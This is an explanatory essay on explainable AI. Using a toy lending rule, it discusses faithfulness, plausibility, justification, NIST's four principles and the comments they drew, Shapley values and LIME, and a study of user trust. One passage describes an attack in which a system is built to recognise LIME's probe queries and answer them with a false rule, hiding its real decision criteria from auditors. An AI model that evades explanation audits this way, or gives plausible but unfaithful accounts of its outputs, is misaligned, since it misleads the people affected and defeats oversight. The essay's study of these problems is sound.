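# What counts as an adequate explanation of an AI system's output, and how explanation relates to accuracy

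## What it means to explain an output, and what it means for the output to be right

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of AI research that aims to give people reasons for what AI systems return or do. Before the field had this name, early expert systems, which applied rules collected from human specialists, often explained a decision by putting those rules into words. The review *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019) reports that researchers found this inadequate and began to supply arguments for particular decisions as well. According to Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (2026), the label XAI came from DARPA, the US defence research agency, in 2016. DARPA wanted systems that people could understand and trust. People also want systems to be right, and a system can be right even when no one can explain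 how it reached its output.

*Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report for the US standards institute NIST, defines three terms. An output is what a system returns or does, such as a loan decision, a list of recommended films or the steering of a car. The process is the design, procedures and workflow behind the output, including the data used to build the system. An explanation is any evidence, support or reasoning about an output or a process. This last definition is deliberately broad, so an explanation can be false or impossible to follow and still count as one.

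### A lender with a two-part rule

A hypothetical lender gives each applicant 2 points for every late payment on record and 5 points for living in a postcode on its list. It refuses anyone who scores 5 or more. One applicant has one late payment and lives in a listed postcode, so she scores 2 + 5 = 7 and the lender refuses her.

The lender wants to avoid loans that go unpaid, so the refusal was correct if the applicant would have failed to repay and a mistake otherwise. We can't tell which from her score, because it is only the lender's estimate of her. Decision accuracy is how often a system's outputs are correct in this sense.

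We can find what in the system produced the refusal by recalculating her score without each factor. Without the late payment she scores 5, which is still a refusal. Without the listed postcode she scores 2 and the lender accepts her, so the postcode made the difference. Philosophers have long tested causes this way, by asking whether an event would still have happened without the supposed cause, and Miller (2017) applies the idea to AI in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. Suppose the lender's letter gives her late payment as the main reason. She will probably believe it, since lenders tend to mind late payments. But the letter is unfaithful, meaning that it does not correctly reflect how the lender reached its decision. Faithfulness is also called explanation accuracy.

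The remaining question is what reason anyone has to believe the refusal was correct. Suppose the lender ran a trial in which it lent to 100 people with scores of 7, and 70 of them failed to repay. The trial gives a justification, which is a reason to believe the output regardless of the process that produced it. The reason would be just as good if the scores had come from a neural network that nobody could follow. The computer scientist Oana-Maria Camburu, whose definition *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) adopts, likewise warns against confusing a faithful explanation with a sound argument for the answer.

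Removing one factor at a time does not always find the cause. An applicant with three late payments and a listed postcode scores 11. Without the late payments she would score 5, and without the postcode, 6. The lender would refuse her at either score because each factor is enough by itself, so a faithful explanation would have to name both. Faithfulness also comes in degrees, as Jacovi and Goldberg argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). A letter telling the first applicant that her late payment "counted against her" would be true, since it added 2 points, but the claim that it was the main reason is false.

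### Right and wrong decisions, faithful and unfaithful explanations

Whether the first applicant would have repaid has no bearing on which part of the rule caught her, so all four combinations can occur.

| | Faithful: "your postcode decided it" | Unfaithful: "your late payment decided it" |
|---|---|---|
| **Right: she would not have repaid** | The lender avoids a loss, and she knows what counted. | The lender avoids a loss, and she has a false idea of why. |
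| **Wrong: she would have repaid** | The lender loses a good customer, and she knows which part of the rule to dispute. | She clears the late payment, applies again, scores 5 and gets a second refusal. |

How convincing the letter sounds doesn't help distinguish these cases. Researchers call this quality plausibility, and *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) defines it as independent of both whether the model was correct and whether the explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst case. Their example is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but false account of how the model reached it.

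Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. Testing whether people make better decisions with explanations than without them does not measure faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random meaningful words in a text when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlighting had nothing to do with how the model worked.

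Researchers therefore use indirect tests. One of them, erasure, removes the factor that supposedly mattered most and checks whether the output changes, as the arithmetic above did for the lender. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) cautions that such tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. Passing one of them is evidence that an explanation is faithful but doesn't prove it.

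### Reading a model and reconstructing it

The lender's rule is a self-interpretable model because anyone can read it, and it serves as its own explanation. If the lender kept the rule secret, the rule would be a black box to outsiders. A large neural network is so complex that it is a black box even to its engineers. For black boxes, people use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after the model has returned its output. Some of these methods estimate how much each input contributed to the output (feature attribution), and others state what change in the input would have changed the output (a counterfactual explanation).

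LIME, a widely used post-hoc method, builds a simple stand-in for the black box. It makes many slightly altered copies of one applicant's details, records what the black box returns for each copy, and fits a weighted sum to the results. The weights serve as the explanation. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, object that a straight line can touch a curve at one point but cannot follow it everywhere, so the weights that fit one applicant will not fit the next. Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, make the more general point that infinitely many explanations fit any single decision, but only one matches the process that produced it. The rule "Refuse anyone with a late payment" fits the first applicant's refusal, and it would keep matching the lender's decisions as long as everyone with a late payment lived in the listed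 postcodes and everyone else lived outside them.

A model that people can read is safer in this respect, but Jacovi and Goldberg want evidence even for these models. Researchers once treated attention, for example, the part of a language model that weights some words more heavily than others, as a built-in explanation, but later studies cast doubt on whether those weights reflect the model's reasoning. Babic and colleagues acknowledge that simple models are also hard to build for images and free text. Exposing a neural network's workings doesn't solve the problem, because a complete and accurate printout of every weight and activation would be useless to nearly everyone.

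Explanations also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output ("your postcode took you over the line"), and a global explanation covers the whole model ("2 points per late payment, 5 for a listed postcode, refusal at 5"). Confusing the two can mislead people even when every statement is true. Suppose 90 of the lender's last 100 refusals went to people with three or more late payments and no listed postcode. Then "most refusals come from late payments" is a true summary of the lender's refusals, but it is the wrong explanation for what happened to the first applicant.

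### Whether a justification can replace an explanation

A justification might be enough to decide whether to accept an output, even without an explanation. Babic and colleagues argue this using a distinction from philosophy between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. An appeal court reviews the reasons that a trial judge wrote down and does not investigate what really moved the judge. Doctors and patients trust paracetamol although pharmacologists still do not fully know how it works. Understanding can even reduce trust. Babic and colleagues imagine a transparent and otherwise fair method of allocating donated organs that marks patients down for driving a red sports car, which anyone would trust less after reading it. They conclude that a reliable and justifiable model deserves trust even if nobody can explain it.

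Many who write about law use "justification" in a wider sense than a reason to believe that an output is correct. For Tajouri and colleagues, an explanation describes how a decision came about, and a justification gives reasons that make it acceptable. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), on what records of decisions should preserve, adopts the same distinction. A decision can be justified in the narrower sense but not in the wider one. The trial with 70 defaults in 100 is a reason to think the refusal correct, but a court might still find it unacceptable to refuse someone because of where she lives. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, Górski (2026) points out that nobody asks judges how their neurons fired, and wants lenders to give applicants a justification in the wider sense, an argument that runs from the facts of the case through the law and the contract to the decision.

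The toy lender exposes a weakness in this position. A late payment is a respectable reason to refuse credit, and an appeal court might well accept it, but it made no difference to this refusal. If a lender may offer any good reason, it can hide its postcode list. Babic and colleagues partly answer this problem, because they would also examine the pattern of outcomes. In one of their examples, an algorithm puts 50 older white patients in poor health ahead of 50 young and healthy black patients in an organ queue. They find that hard to justify, but they add that someone could defend even this order if it came from a random draw, and they leave open whether the process or the outcomes should decide. Comparing refusals across neighbourhoods would probably expose the lender's postcode list, but this requires many cases, and an applicant has only her own. Sheh and Monteath hold that people need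 to know whether an explanation came from the actual decision process if they are to correct faults or check compliance with rules, and the lender's case seems to support them.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is what people feel or do, while trustworthiness is whether the system deserves that trust. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) warns that the two do not automatically match. Research reviewed in *The Importance of Distrust in AI* (2023) indicates that users' expertise and personality, which are not properties of the system, also affect their trust.

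*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) calls trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it. The paper proposes testing this by measuring people's trust, making the model better or worse, and measuring their trust again. If trust doesn't change, something else was causing it, perhaps an attractive interface. Trust based on the lender's letter about late payments would fail this test, because the lender could make its postcode list far worse without changing the letter.

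Warranted trust in a system can come from seeing how it reasons or how it performs, just as a patient may trust a doctor for citing good studies or for a long record of correct diagnoses. To base trust on reasoning, a user needs to understand the system's real process and have some idea of what good reasoning on the subject looks like. Performance warrants trust only if the test cases resemble the cases to come, so a lending trial from another city ten years ago would support very little.

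An explanation can also make a system more useful without making it more accurate. Suppose the lender is right about 90% of applicants from unlisted postcodes and 10% of those from listed ones, and the two groups are the same size. Overall, it is right half the time, no better than a coin toss. A loan officer who knows about the postcode list and sees the accuracy for each group can rely on the decisions for the first group and set aside those for the second. Jacovi and Miller use a similar case to argue that trusting a model to be correct means being able to tell when it will be correct.

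### Who is asking, and for what

The applicant wants to know what to do next. It helps her to know that her postcode alone is enough for a refusal, so clearing the late payment will not change this lender's decision and she should try another lender. An engineer wants the whole rule, the origin of the postcode list and the error rates for different groups. A regulator wants to know whether postcode is a lawful ground for refusal, whether the lender treats everyone by the same rule, and whether the list is a proxy for race.

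No single text serves all three audiences. Tajouri and colleagues write several versions for one credit refusal. The applicant learns that an extra 100 euros of monthly income would bring approval, the auditor reads about a regulatory threshold, and the developer gets the contribution of each input and a warning about errors for applicants under 30. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) says that developers' explanations must above all be faithful and detailed, while those for affected people must be accessible enough to help them seek redress. An explanation is meaningful if the person it is for understands it, and neither a readable model nor a plausible post-hoc account guarantees that, as *GFGE* (2026) observes. Górski reports that when researchers showed lawyers passages with the influential words highlighted, the lawyers, who work with facts and chains of argument, were unsure what to make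 of them. Explanations that do not suit the reader can also do harm. *Who Are You Explaining To?* (2026) cites experiments in which they led to misplaced reliance even though the underlying evidence was correct.

Purpose also affects how much faithfulness matters. When a service robot does something surprising, Sheh and Monteath think it may be better to give the user an explanation that is easy to accept than one that is true. That seems tolerable for a robot that took the long way round a building, but it would not be tolerable for the lender, because the applicant will act on the explanation.

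Any explanation of an AI system's output therefore raises four questions: who wanted it and for what purpose, whether it was faithful, whether the person it was for understood it, and whether anyone could have checked the output without it. The letter about the late payment went to an applicant who wanted to know what to change. It was unfaithful, and because she understood it, she would waste her time on the wrong remedy. The refusal is also very hard to check, because a lender that turns an applicant away never finds out whether she would have repaid. It does learn which loans it was wrong to grant within a few years, as borrowers stop paying.

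## The four principles of the US standards institute NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government's measurement agency. In February 2019 a presidential order directed it to plan standards that would support public trust in AI (Inside Global Tech, *AI Standards Update*, 2020). On 18 August 2020 five researchers proposed four principles in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Draft)* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2020), and NIST invited comments until 15 October. The final report, with two more authors, came out in September 2021. Jonathon Phillips, the lead author, said in NIST's news release for the draft, "I don't think we know yet what the right benchmarks are for explainability."

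The authors reworded all four principles between the two versions. The draft wording below comes from an extract that ComplexDiscovery's *Content Assessment* (2020) reprinted.

| Principle | Draft, August 2020 | Final report, September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Systems deliver evidence or reasons "for all outputs". | A system "delivers or contains" evidence or reasons "for outputs and/or processes". |
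| Meaningful | Explanations are "understandable to individual users". | Explanations are "understandable to the intended consumer(s)". |
| Explanation Accuracy | The explanation "correctly reflects the system's process for generating the output". | The explanation correctly reflects "the reason for generating the output", or accurately reflects "the system's process", or both. |
| Knowledge Limits | The system operates only in the conditions it was designed for "or when the system reaches a sufficient confidence in its output". | The system operates only in the conditions it was designed for "and when it reaches sufficient confidence in its output". |

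### What each principle requires

The Explanation principle requires only that a system supply an explanation in NIST's broad sense. Phillips and colleagues state that it sets no standard of quality, so the lender's false letter about the late payment satisfies it, as would a printout of every weight in a neural network. Haga and Vickers (2020), commenting for the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research organisation, complained that the draft gave very little guidance on what an explanation should contain. They wanted it to cover, for example, where the training data came from, who was responsible for the data, and how the outputs compared with measures of performance and discrimination.

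The Meaningful principle adds that the intended recipient must understand the explanation. What people understand depends on what they already know, and it changes as they gain experience with a system. In the news release, Phillips illustrated this with two *Star Trek* characters. A doctor may need only Spock's technical account of why a machine recommends a treatment, while the patient may want Captain Kirk's account of what it means for his life. In the final report, understanding is the only test, but a line Haga and Vickers quote from the draft also allowed an explanation to pass if it was "useful to complete a task". Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary program, which highlights random punctuation whenever the model is wrong, would have passed on that ground.

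The letter about the late payment also satisfies the Meaningful principle, because the applicant understood it. It fails the Explanation Accuracy principle, because the late payment did not decide her case.

The Meaningful and Explanation Accuracy principles are in tension because a full account of a complex system is usually too long to follow, and a short one leaves out most of the system. Haga and Vickers give the example of a regression, a weighted sum of inputs, with thousands of variables. Its weights describe exactly how it works, but nobody could take them all in. An alert from the US National Weather Service, "Tornado Warning: Take Action!", is the opposite case. Phillips and colleagues count the first two words as an explanation for the last two. The alert doesn't say why forecasters issued the warning, so it might score badly for accuracy, but in an emergency a wide audience has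 to understand it at once. More detail can still help with people who have learned to ignore warnings after too many false alarms.

Phillips and colleagues address the conflict by letting the standard of accuracy vary with the audience, much as a neuroscientist describes the same finding differently to a colleague, a student and a parent. It seems right to let the standard permit omissions, but it should not permit falsehoods. The tornado warning leaves out the reason for the alert but says nothing untrue, while the lender's letter, which is just as short, names the wrong cause.

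Knowledge Limits concerns when a system should answer at all. An apple is outside a bird classifier's domain, so if the classifier is given a photograph of one, it should return a message that it found no bird. Phillips and colleagues regard this message as both an answer and an explanation. A photograph of a bird is within the domain, but if it is too blurry for the classifier to be confident enough about the species, the classifier should report that it found a bird and could not identify the species.

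The change from "or" to "and" affects the apple example. A classifier designed only for birds might match the apple to a robin with 98% confidence. Read literally, the draft would allow it to answer on the basis of that confidence alone. The final wording also requires the image to be of the kind the classifier was designed for.

Hyatt (2020) objected that the draft seemed to leave a system only two choices, to answer or to decline. People often have to act on uncertain information, and a forecast of 50% for one outcome and 25% for another can be more useful than no answer, provided the percentages are reliable. In his version of the blurry photograph example, the classifier would list the species that the colouring suggests, with a probability for each, and name those it can rule out. The final report kept the confidence threshold.

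### Which systems need an explanation

The draft's requirement that systems give reasons for "all outputs" drew the most resistance from industry. ITI (2020), a trade association for technology companies, questioned the draft, which it read as assuming that every AI system must be explainable. It contrasted a program that turns a profile picture into a Renaissance portrait, which probably needs no explanation, with one that decides a mortgage application. Bradley (2020) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce, in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Draft NISTIR 8312)*, that the draft's word "obligates" was too strong, though it might suit decisions such as hiring.

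Google (2020) wanted the principles to apply in proportion to risk. Someone who dislikes a film recommendation can skip it without caring why it appeared, but a system that reviews loan applications may have to follow the principles closely. Google also argued that large models could not satisfy a literal reading of Explanation Accuracy. Its example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI had released that year. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Google said that an account of how all those weights interacted to produce one answer would be incomprehensible, and that producing one for every answer would take too much computation. It added that using a model simple enough to explain would make many answers less accurate. Phillips and colleagues cite Cynthia Rudin's argument that this loss is often avoidable.

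The GPT-3 example shows that a complete explanation can be useless, but a short one could still be faithful. It might name the one part of a question that changed the answer and leave out billions of weights that made no difference worth mentioning. Google's comment is a more persuasive argument against requiring completeness than against requiring faithfulness.

In the final report, NIST acknowledges that "not all AI systems may require explanations" and applies the principles only to systems that are intended or required to be explainable. NIST says that a public workshop and the comment period informed the principles, but it does not attribute this change to any particular comment.

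The phrase "outputs and/or processes" is also new. Google had argued that a general description of a system can be more useful than reasons for each output. It cited model cards, which briefly describe a model's design, limitations and appropriate uses, and investigations carried out after a system has caused harm. Under the final wording, such a description can satisfy the Explanation principle by itself. This could leave the refused applicant worse off. If the lender published its two-part rule, she could add up her own score and see that the postcode decided it. If the lender instead used a neural network and published a model card, she would learn how the system was built and tested, but not why it refused her.

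Several smaller revisions also match complaints in the comments, though again no connection is stated. Haga and Vickers pointed out that the draft defined an output as the result of a query, which makes little sense for a self-driving car that is steering, braking and running its wipers at once. The final definition includes actions, and automated driving is one of its examples. Bradley doubted that developers could tailor explanations to each individual and suggested tailoring them to groups. The final report refers to groups such as developers and end users. The draft also sorted explanations into five categories, including "user benefit" and "societal acceptance". IEEE, the engineers' association, called the definitions circular, because the draft defined an explanation for user benefit as one that informed the user. The final report instead describes explanations by their purpose and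 style, although its abstract still refers to five categories.

NIST did not adopt every suggestion. ITI had asked it to call the four items "attributes" because ITI feared that policymakers would treat "principles" as settled. ITI had also warned against using the four items to test or certify products.

### An explanation that passes and still falls short

Patel (2020) tried to show that an explanation could meet all four principles and still be inadequate. In his example, a self-driving car hits a pedestrian while avoiding another car. When asked why, the system reports that it swerved left to avoid a collision between cars. The system has given a reason, anyone can understand it, it is true, and the car was driving in conditions it was designed for.

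An investigator would still not know why the car hit the pedestrian. The car's designers may have given other cars a higher priority than people. The car may have calculated that it was less likely to hit the pedestrian than the other car. Or it may never have detected the pedestrian. The explanation fits all three possibilities, though each calls for a different repair. Patel proposed a fifth principle, comprehensiveness, which would require an explanation to reveal what information the system had and what it left out of its decision.

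He anticipated the reply that Explanation Accuracy already covers this. He argued that even if a system gave a complete and true list of the factors in its decision, people would still need to know which factors it should have considered but did not. His argument is only partly convincing, because an investigator could see from a complete list that the pedestrian was missing. But the final report lets explanations be brief, so a system can satisfy the principle without a complete list. An explanation also cannot mention everything the system ignored, such as the colour of every parked car. Someone has to decide which of the ignored factors matter, and that is a judgement about how cars ought to drive.

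The investigator would benefit from being able to ask follow-up questions. Phillips and colleagues distinguish between fixed explanations, explanations that respond to a user's query, and two-way conversations in which the system can also ask for clarification. In 2021 they wrote that they knew of no existing two-way explanations. Chatbots have since made such conversations common, but a fluent answer about the pedestrian could be as unfaithful as the lender's letter.

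Datta, Sen and Gopinath (2020), commenting for Truera, a company that made software for explaining models, asked for more on the quality of explanations. They wanted a meaningful explanation to also be sufficient, so that a person who has it can reach the model's decision independently. The car's explanation fails this test because someone who knew only that the car avoids other cars could not have predicted that it would steer into a person.

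Datta and colleagues also wanted explanations to distinguish the features that drive a model's prediction from features that are merely correlated with them. For this they favoured Shapley values, which come from game theory. The method treats the inputs as players who join a team one at a time, and the output as the team's payoff. It credits each input with the change in payoff when it joins, averaged over every possible joining order.

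We can work out the Shapley values for the lender's rule by hand, counting a refusal as 1 and an acceptance as 0. The first applicant has one late payment (2 points) and a listed postcode (5 points), and the lender refuses at 5 or more. Adding the late payment first leaves the result at 0, and adding the postcode then raises it to 1. If the postcode is added first, it raises the result to 1 and the late payment changes nothing. The postcode accounts for the whole change in both orders, so its Shapley value is 1 and the late payment's is 0.

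Removing one factor at a time missed both causes for the applicant with three late payments and a listed postcode. Whichever factor is added first changes the result from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in half of the orders, so the method gives each a value of ½.

Two inputs can form only four teams, counting the empty one, but 30 inputs can form more than a billion. Software therefore usually estimates the Shapley values, and the estimates can be wrong. Gopinath warns in *NISTIR 832 Review* that some versions of SHAP, the best-known software for this purpose, do not estimate Shapley values at all.

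### Explanation accuracy and correct decisions

Phillips and colleagues distinguish decision accuracy from explanation accuracy, and none of the four principles requires a system's outputs to be correct. Suppose the lender replaces its false letter with an honest one: "You scored 7. Your listed postcode gave you 5 points, and 5 is enough for a refusal." The reason given is now understandable and true. If the lender designed the rule for applicants like these and is confident in it, the system satisfies all four principles, even if its decisions are wrong for half of them.

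The Knowledge Limits principle comes closest to excluding such a system, but a system can be confident and wrong. Datta and colleagues pointed out that a model trained on plenty of data can reproduce human biases with great confidence, and they wanted the principle to cover bias too. ITI noted that being able to explain a decision doesn't make it right. Haga and Vickers argued that a faithful explanation might even do harm, because someone who sees that a simple explanatory model closely matches the original may become overconfident in both, even when neither matches reality. They asked NIST to say more about how the two kinds of accuracy interact. The Center for Data Innovation (2020) wanted NIST to add decision accuracy to the draft's list of properties that support trust.

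The final report's summary lists accuracy as one of the characteristics of trustworthy AI, alongside explainability, safety, privacy and others. Its opening story still ties trust closely to explanation. One author's father had cancer, and his oncologist answered his questions and took him through the options. According to the report, the father trusted the treatment because the doctor had explained the process in a way he could understand. This is a good account of why he felt trust, but whether the treatment deserved it depended on how patients like him had fared, which the story leaves out.

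### How to measure the principles

Researchers can test whether an explanation is meaningful by checking whether people can predict the system's behaviour. In forward simulation, they give a person an input and ask what the system will return. Someone who had read the lender's rule should be able to say that the lender will accept an applicant with two late payments and an unlisted postcode, since she scores 4. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input with its output and predicts what the output would be if the input changed. If that applicant moved to a listed postcode, she would score 9 and the lender would refuse her.

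Phillips and colleagues describe a study by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which participants tried to predict a model's estimates of house prices. A less transparent version of the model could make this easier than a more transparent one, perhaps because the extra information overwhelmed people. Publishing more about a model therefore does not guarantee that people will understand it better.

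Other researchers measure whether explanations help people perform a task better, such as telling genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, or ask people to rate how satisfying an explanation is. These measures fit the final definition of Meaningful less well. The punctuation program would do well on the task measure, and the lender's false letter could be rated as satisfying.

Explanation Accuracy is harder to test because it requires comparing the explanation with what happened inside the system. One approach treats the system's outputs as the correct answers and counts how often a simple explanatory model returns the same ones. Phillips and colleagues cite work by Lakkaraju and Bastani showing that this is not enough, since a model can match the predictions and still mislead people about the reasons. The rule "Refuse anyone with a late payment" could mislead the lender's applicants in this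 way. Another approach is erasure, which researchers apply to images by deleting the pixels that an explanation marks as important.

A system's owner can also deliberately make an explanation misleading. The final report describes an attack by Slack and colleagues on methods like LIME. Many of the altered copies that LIME feeds to a system look unlike any real case, so an unscrupulous lender could add a component that recognises them. The system would then apply the postcode rule to real applicants and a rule based only on late payments to the altered copies. LIME would report that late payments drive the system, which would be accurate for its own queries, but every decision about a real person would still depend on the postcode.

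Hall (2020), in *Comments on NIST XAI Draft Whitepaper*, pressed NIST for concrete guidance. He reported that major lenders were worried about spending years and millions of dollars on explanations, only to find that the method was inaccurate or that regulators would not accept it. His firm, bnh.ai, had tested explanation methods by creating artificial data in which the true causes are known and checking whether a method finds them, as one could do with the toy lender's rule. It had also made small changes to the model or data to see whether the explanations changed a lot. Such tests seem practical even for a small company, though a method that works on artificial data may fail on a more complicated real system.

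In the final report, Phillips and colleagues review many tests but don't set a pass mark or recommend one test over the rest. They write that measures of explanation accuracy may not be universal. A lender could learn from the report what researchers had tried, but not what to show a regulator.

The report says very little about Knowledge Limits. It states that its authors knew of only limited work on developing and evaluating this principle, and it omits the principle from its discussion of measurement. But Datta and colleagues had told NIST that statisticians and machine-learning researchers already studied part of the problem under the name of calibration. If a well-calibrated classifier gives 100 identifications a confidence of 70% each, about 70 of them will be right. Checking calibration would test a bird classifier on blurry photographs of birds but not on photographs of apples, because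 good calibration on birds is no guide to how confident the system will be about something else.

Hall also noted that companies increasingly sell models as ready-made components, and a buyer may use one for a purpose its developers never considered. He compared this to prescribing a drug for an unapproved use. The classifier might be unable to detect the unintended use, because the images could look normal.

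### People do not meet the principles either

Phillips and colleagues also used existing psychology research to assess how well people meet the four principles. People can usually give a reason for what they did, but having to give one can make their decisions worse, particularly when expertise has made a skill automatic. For example, people tend to do badly when asked directly whether someone is lying, and can do better on tasks that measure their judgement indirectly.

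People often misunderstand the reasons others give them. Phillips and colleagues cite a review of how forensic scientists present evidence to juries. The review found that most types of explanation were misleading or likely to confuse.

People can fail to meet the Explanation Accuracy principle by inventing reasons for their decisions and believing them. In studies of choice blindness, people defend choices they never made. In one experiment, by Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and colleagues, shoppers tasted two jams and picked one. The researchers secretly switched the jams and asked the shoppers to explain their preference, and many gave reasons for choosing the jam they had rejected. People are also wrong about which facial features they use to recognise someone, even when they recognise the person correctly, so a correct decision can come with a false explanation in people as well as in machines.

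People do somewhat better on Knowledge Limits. Most are poor at estimating how their ability compares with others', but their confidence in a particular answer predicts whether it is correct better than chance. An eyewitness's confidence is also informative if the police have not influenced the witness and little time has passed.

Haga and Vickers wanted NIST to cut this comparison, but NIST kept it. They objected that it mixed novices with experts and dwelt on human weaknesses, and that many AI systems aren't meant to imitate human decisions. They suggested that if NIST did keep it, AI should be compared with people whose job is to explain complicated things, such as teachers and journalists. They have a point about the evidence, because choosing jam in a shop is very different from writing a court judgment, which a judge has to support with facts and law that others can check. The studies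 show that people can sincerely give false reasons, but not how often professionals do so in decisions that matter.

### Whether to ask more of machines than of people

In its news release, NIST described an "apparent double standard" between what people expect of machines and what they expect of each other. Bradley worried that if people cannot meet the principles, the systems they design may struggle to meet them too, and that a benchmark built on the principles could be too demanding.

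The philosopher John Zerilli and co-authors had already argued in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that the bar was unrealistically high, possibly because people overestimate how transparent human decisions are. When we ask a person to explain a decision, we expect to hear about their beliefs, goals and reasons, not what happened in their brain. Zerilli and co-authors think algorithmic decisions should be explained in roughly the same terms, in preference to describing a system's internal machinery. Górski's remark that nobody asks judges how their neurons fired makes a similar point.

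In *Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (2022), Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh argue that algorithms should have to meet a higher standard of transparency than people do in some situations, and they draw consequences for automated transport. Patel's car suggests why someone might agree with them. From a human driver, "I swerved to avoid the other car" might be enough, because we can assume that the driver knew what a pedestrian was and did not want to hit one. We can't assume either about the car, so investigators have to look at its machinery to find out whether it detected the pedestrian.

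There are also practical reasons to hold AI systems to a higher standard. Engineers can run the same applicant through the lender's system a thousand times, changing one detail each time, but nobody can return a loan officer to an earlier state of mind. The system may also decide every application the lender receives, so a hidden fault in it affects far more people than one officer's prejudice. These reasons support asking for a faithful account where one is possible. They are weaker reasons to reject a system nobody can explain in favour of a person whose explanations may be invented, particularly if the system is right more often.

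### Explanation in the AI Risk Management Framework

The four principles were one part of a larger plan. While NIST was still collecting comments on the draft, the law firm Wiley wrote in *Can AI Explain Itself?* that it expected NIST to build a framework for managing AI risks, like its existing ones for cybersecurity and privacy, with explanation as one component. NIST asked for public input on such a framework in July 2021 and published the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023.

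The framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI include "valid and reliable", which covers accuracy, and "explainable and interpretable". NIST calls validity and reliability a necessary condition of trustworthiness and presents them as the base for the other characteristics. A lender's system that is wrong half the time would therefore not be trustworthy, even if the lender's letters explained its decisions honestly. NIST also acknowledges that an organisation may have to trade predictive accuracy against interpretability, and leaves the organisation to decide how to do so in its own circumstances.

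It separates two ideas that the four principles had treated together. Explainability concerns the mechanisms by which a system operates, and interpretability concerns what its output means given the system's purpose. David Broniatowski, who worked on both versions of the four principles, had argued in a separate 2021 NIST report that the two were distinct requirements. For the refused applicant, explainability covers the points for each factor. Interpretability covers what a score of 7 means, which is the lender's estimate of the risk that she will not repay, not a judgment of her character.

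In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. It did not recommend changing the separation between "valid and reliable" and "explainable and interpretable".

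## Two rain forecasters: the argument that accuracy should come first

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, told NIST in October 2020 that its draft principles underrated accuracy. In its letter, the Center compared two systems that predict whether it will rain today: one that is right 9 times in 10 but gives no explanation, and one that is right 7 times in 10 and lists the main factors it uses, such as air temperature, air pressure and wind speed. The Center thought people might trust the second system less because it is wrong more often. It added that drivers trust their cars even though few of them know how fuel injectors or anti-lock brakes work.

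*Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* quotes a similar case that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had raised on Twitter that February. A cancer patient can choose between a human surgeon who cures 80% of patients and an AI surgeon that cures 90% but cannot explain how it works. Hinton asked, "Do you want the AI surgeon to be illegal?"

The Center's argument has four steps:

1. People trust an accurate system that explains nothing more than a less accurate system that explains itself.
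2. So accuracy does more than explanation to make people trust a system.
3. So, at least in some cases, accuracy matters more than explanation in creating trustworthy AI.
4. So NIST should list accuracy among the properties that support trust, and say that explanation is not necessarily as important.

Steps 1 and 2 are about trust, and step 3 is about trustworthiness. A survey of users' feelings can't establish step 3, though it may well be true, since a forecaster that is right more often is usually a better guide.

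Hinton's version avoids this problem because it is about cures. Banning the AI surgeon would mean 10 fewer cures in every 100 patients, whatever the patients felt about it. But his version assumes that the average cure rate is the right guide for each patient.

### The study of offensive tweets

The Center relied on a single experiment for evidence about trust. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) asked 327 people to imagine running a company's social media page for teenagers and young adults. Each participant labelled 15 tweets as offensive or not. The researchers then showed them an automatic classifier's verdicts on 15 "very similar" tweets, which were actually the same ones, to see who would change a label after seeing the verdict. Participants then completed a 19-item questionnaire about trust. The researchers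 excluded 41 people, for reasons such as failing an attention check, which left 286 valid responses.

The three classifiers were right about 97%, 76% and 3% of the time. The 3% classifier used the same network as the 97% one but was trained on reversed labels. Some participants saw colour highlighting on the four words that had most influenced each verdict, some saw it on four random words, and some saw no highlighting. Combining the three classifiers with the three highlighting conditions made nine groups of about 32 people each.

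Papenmeier and colleagues also checked that the highlights were faithful. They cut each tweet down to its four highlighted words and ran the classifier again. It returned the same classification at least 97% of the time when the highlighted words were the influential ones, and 72% to 77% of the time when they were random.

The average trust scores from the questionnaire were as follows, with higher numbers meaning more trust:

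| Classifier | Faithful highlights | Random highlights | No highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% accurate | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| 76% accurate | 2.6 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 3% accurate | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The comparison closest to the Center's example is between the 97% classifier without highlights, which scored 3.0, and the 76% classifier with faithful highlights, which scored 2.6. This result supports the Center's guess about the two forecasters. The Center also correctly reported that any explanation lowered trust in the most accurate classifier, while only the unfaithful explanation lowered trust in the 76% classifier.

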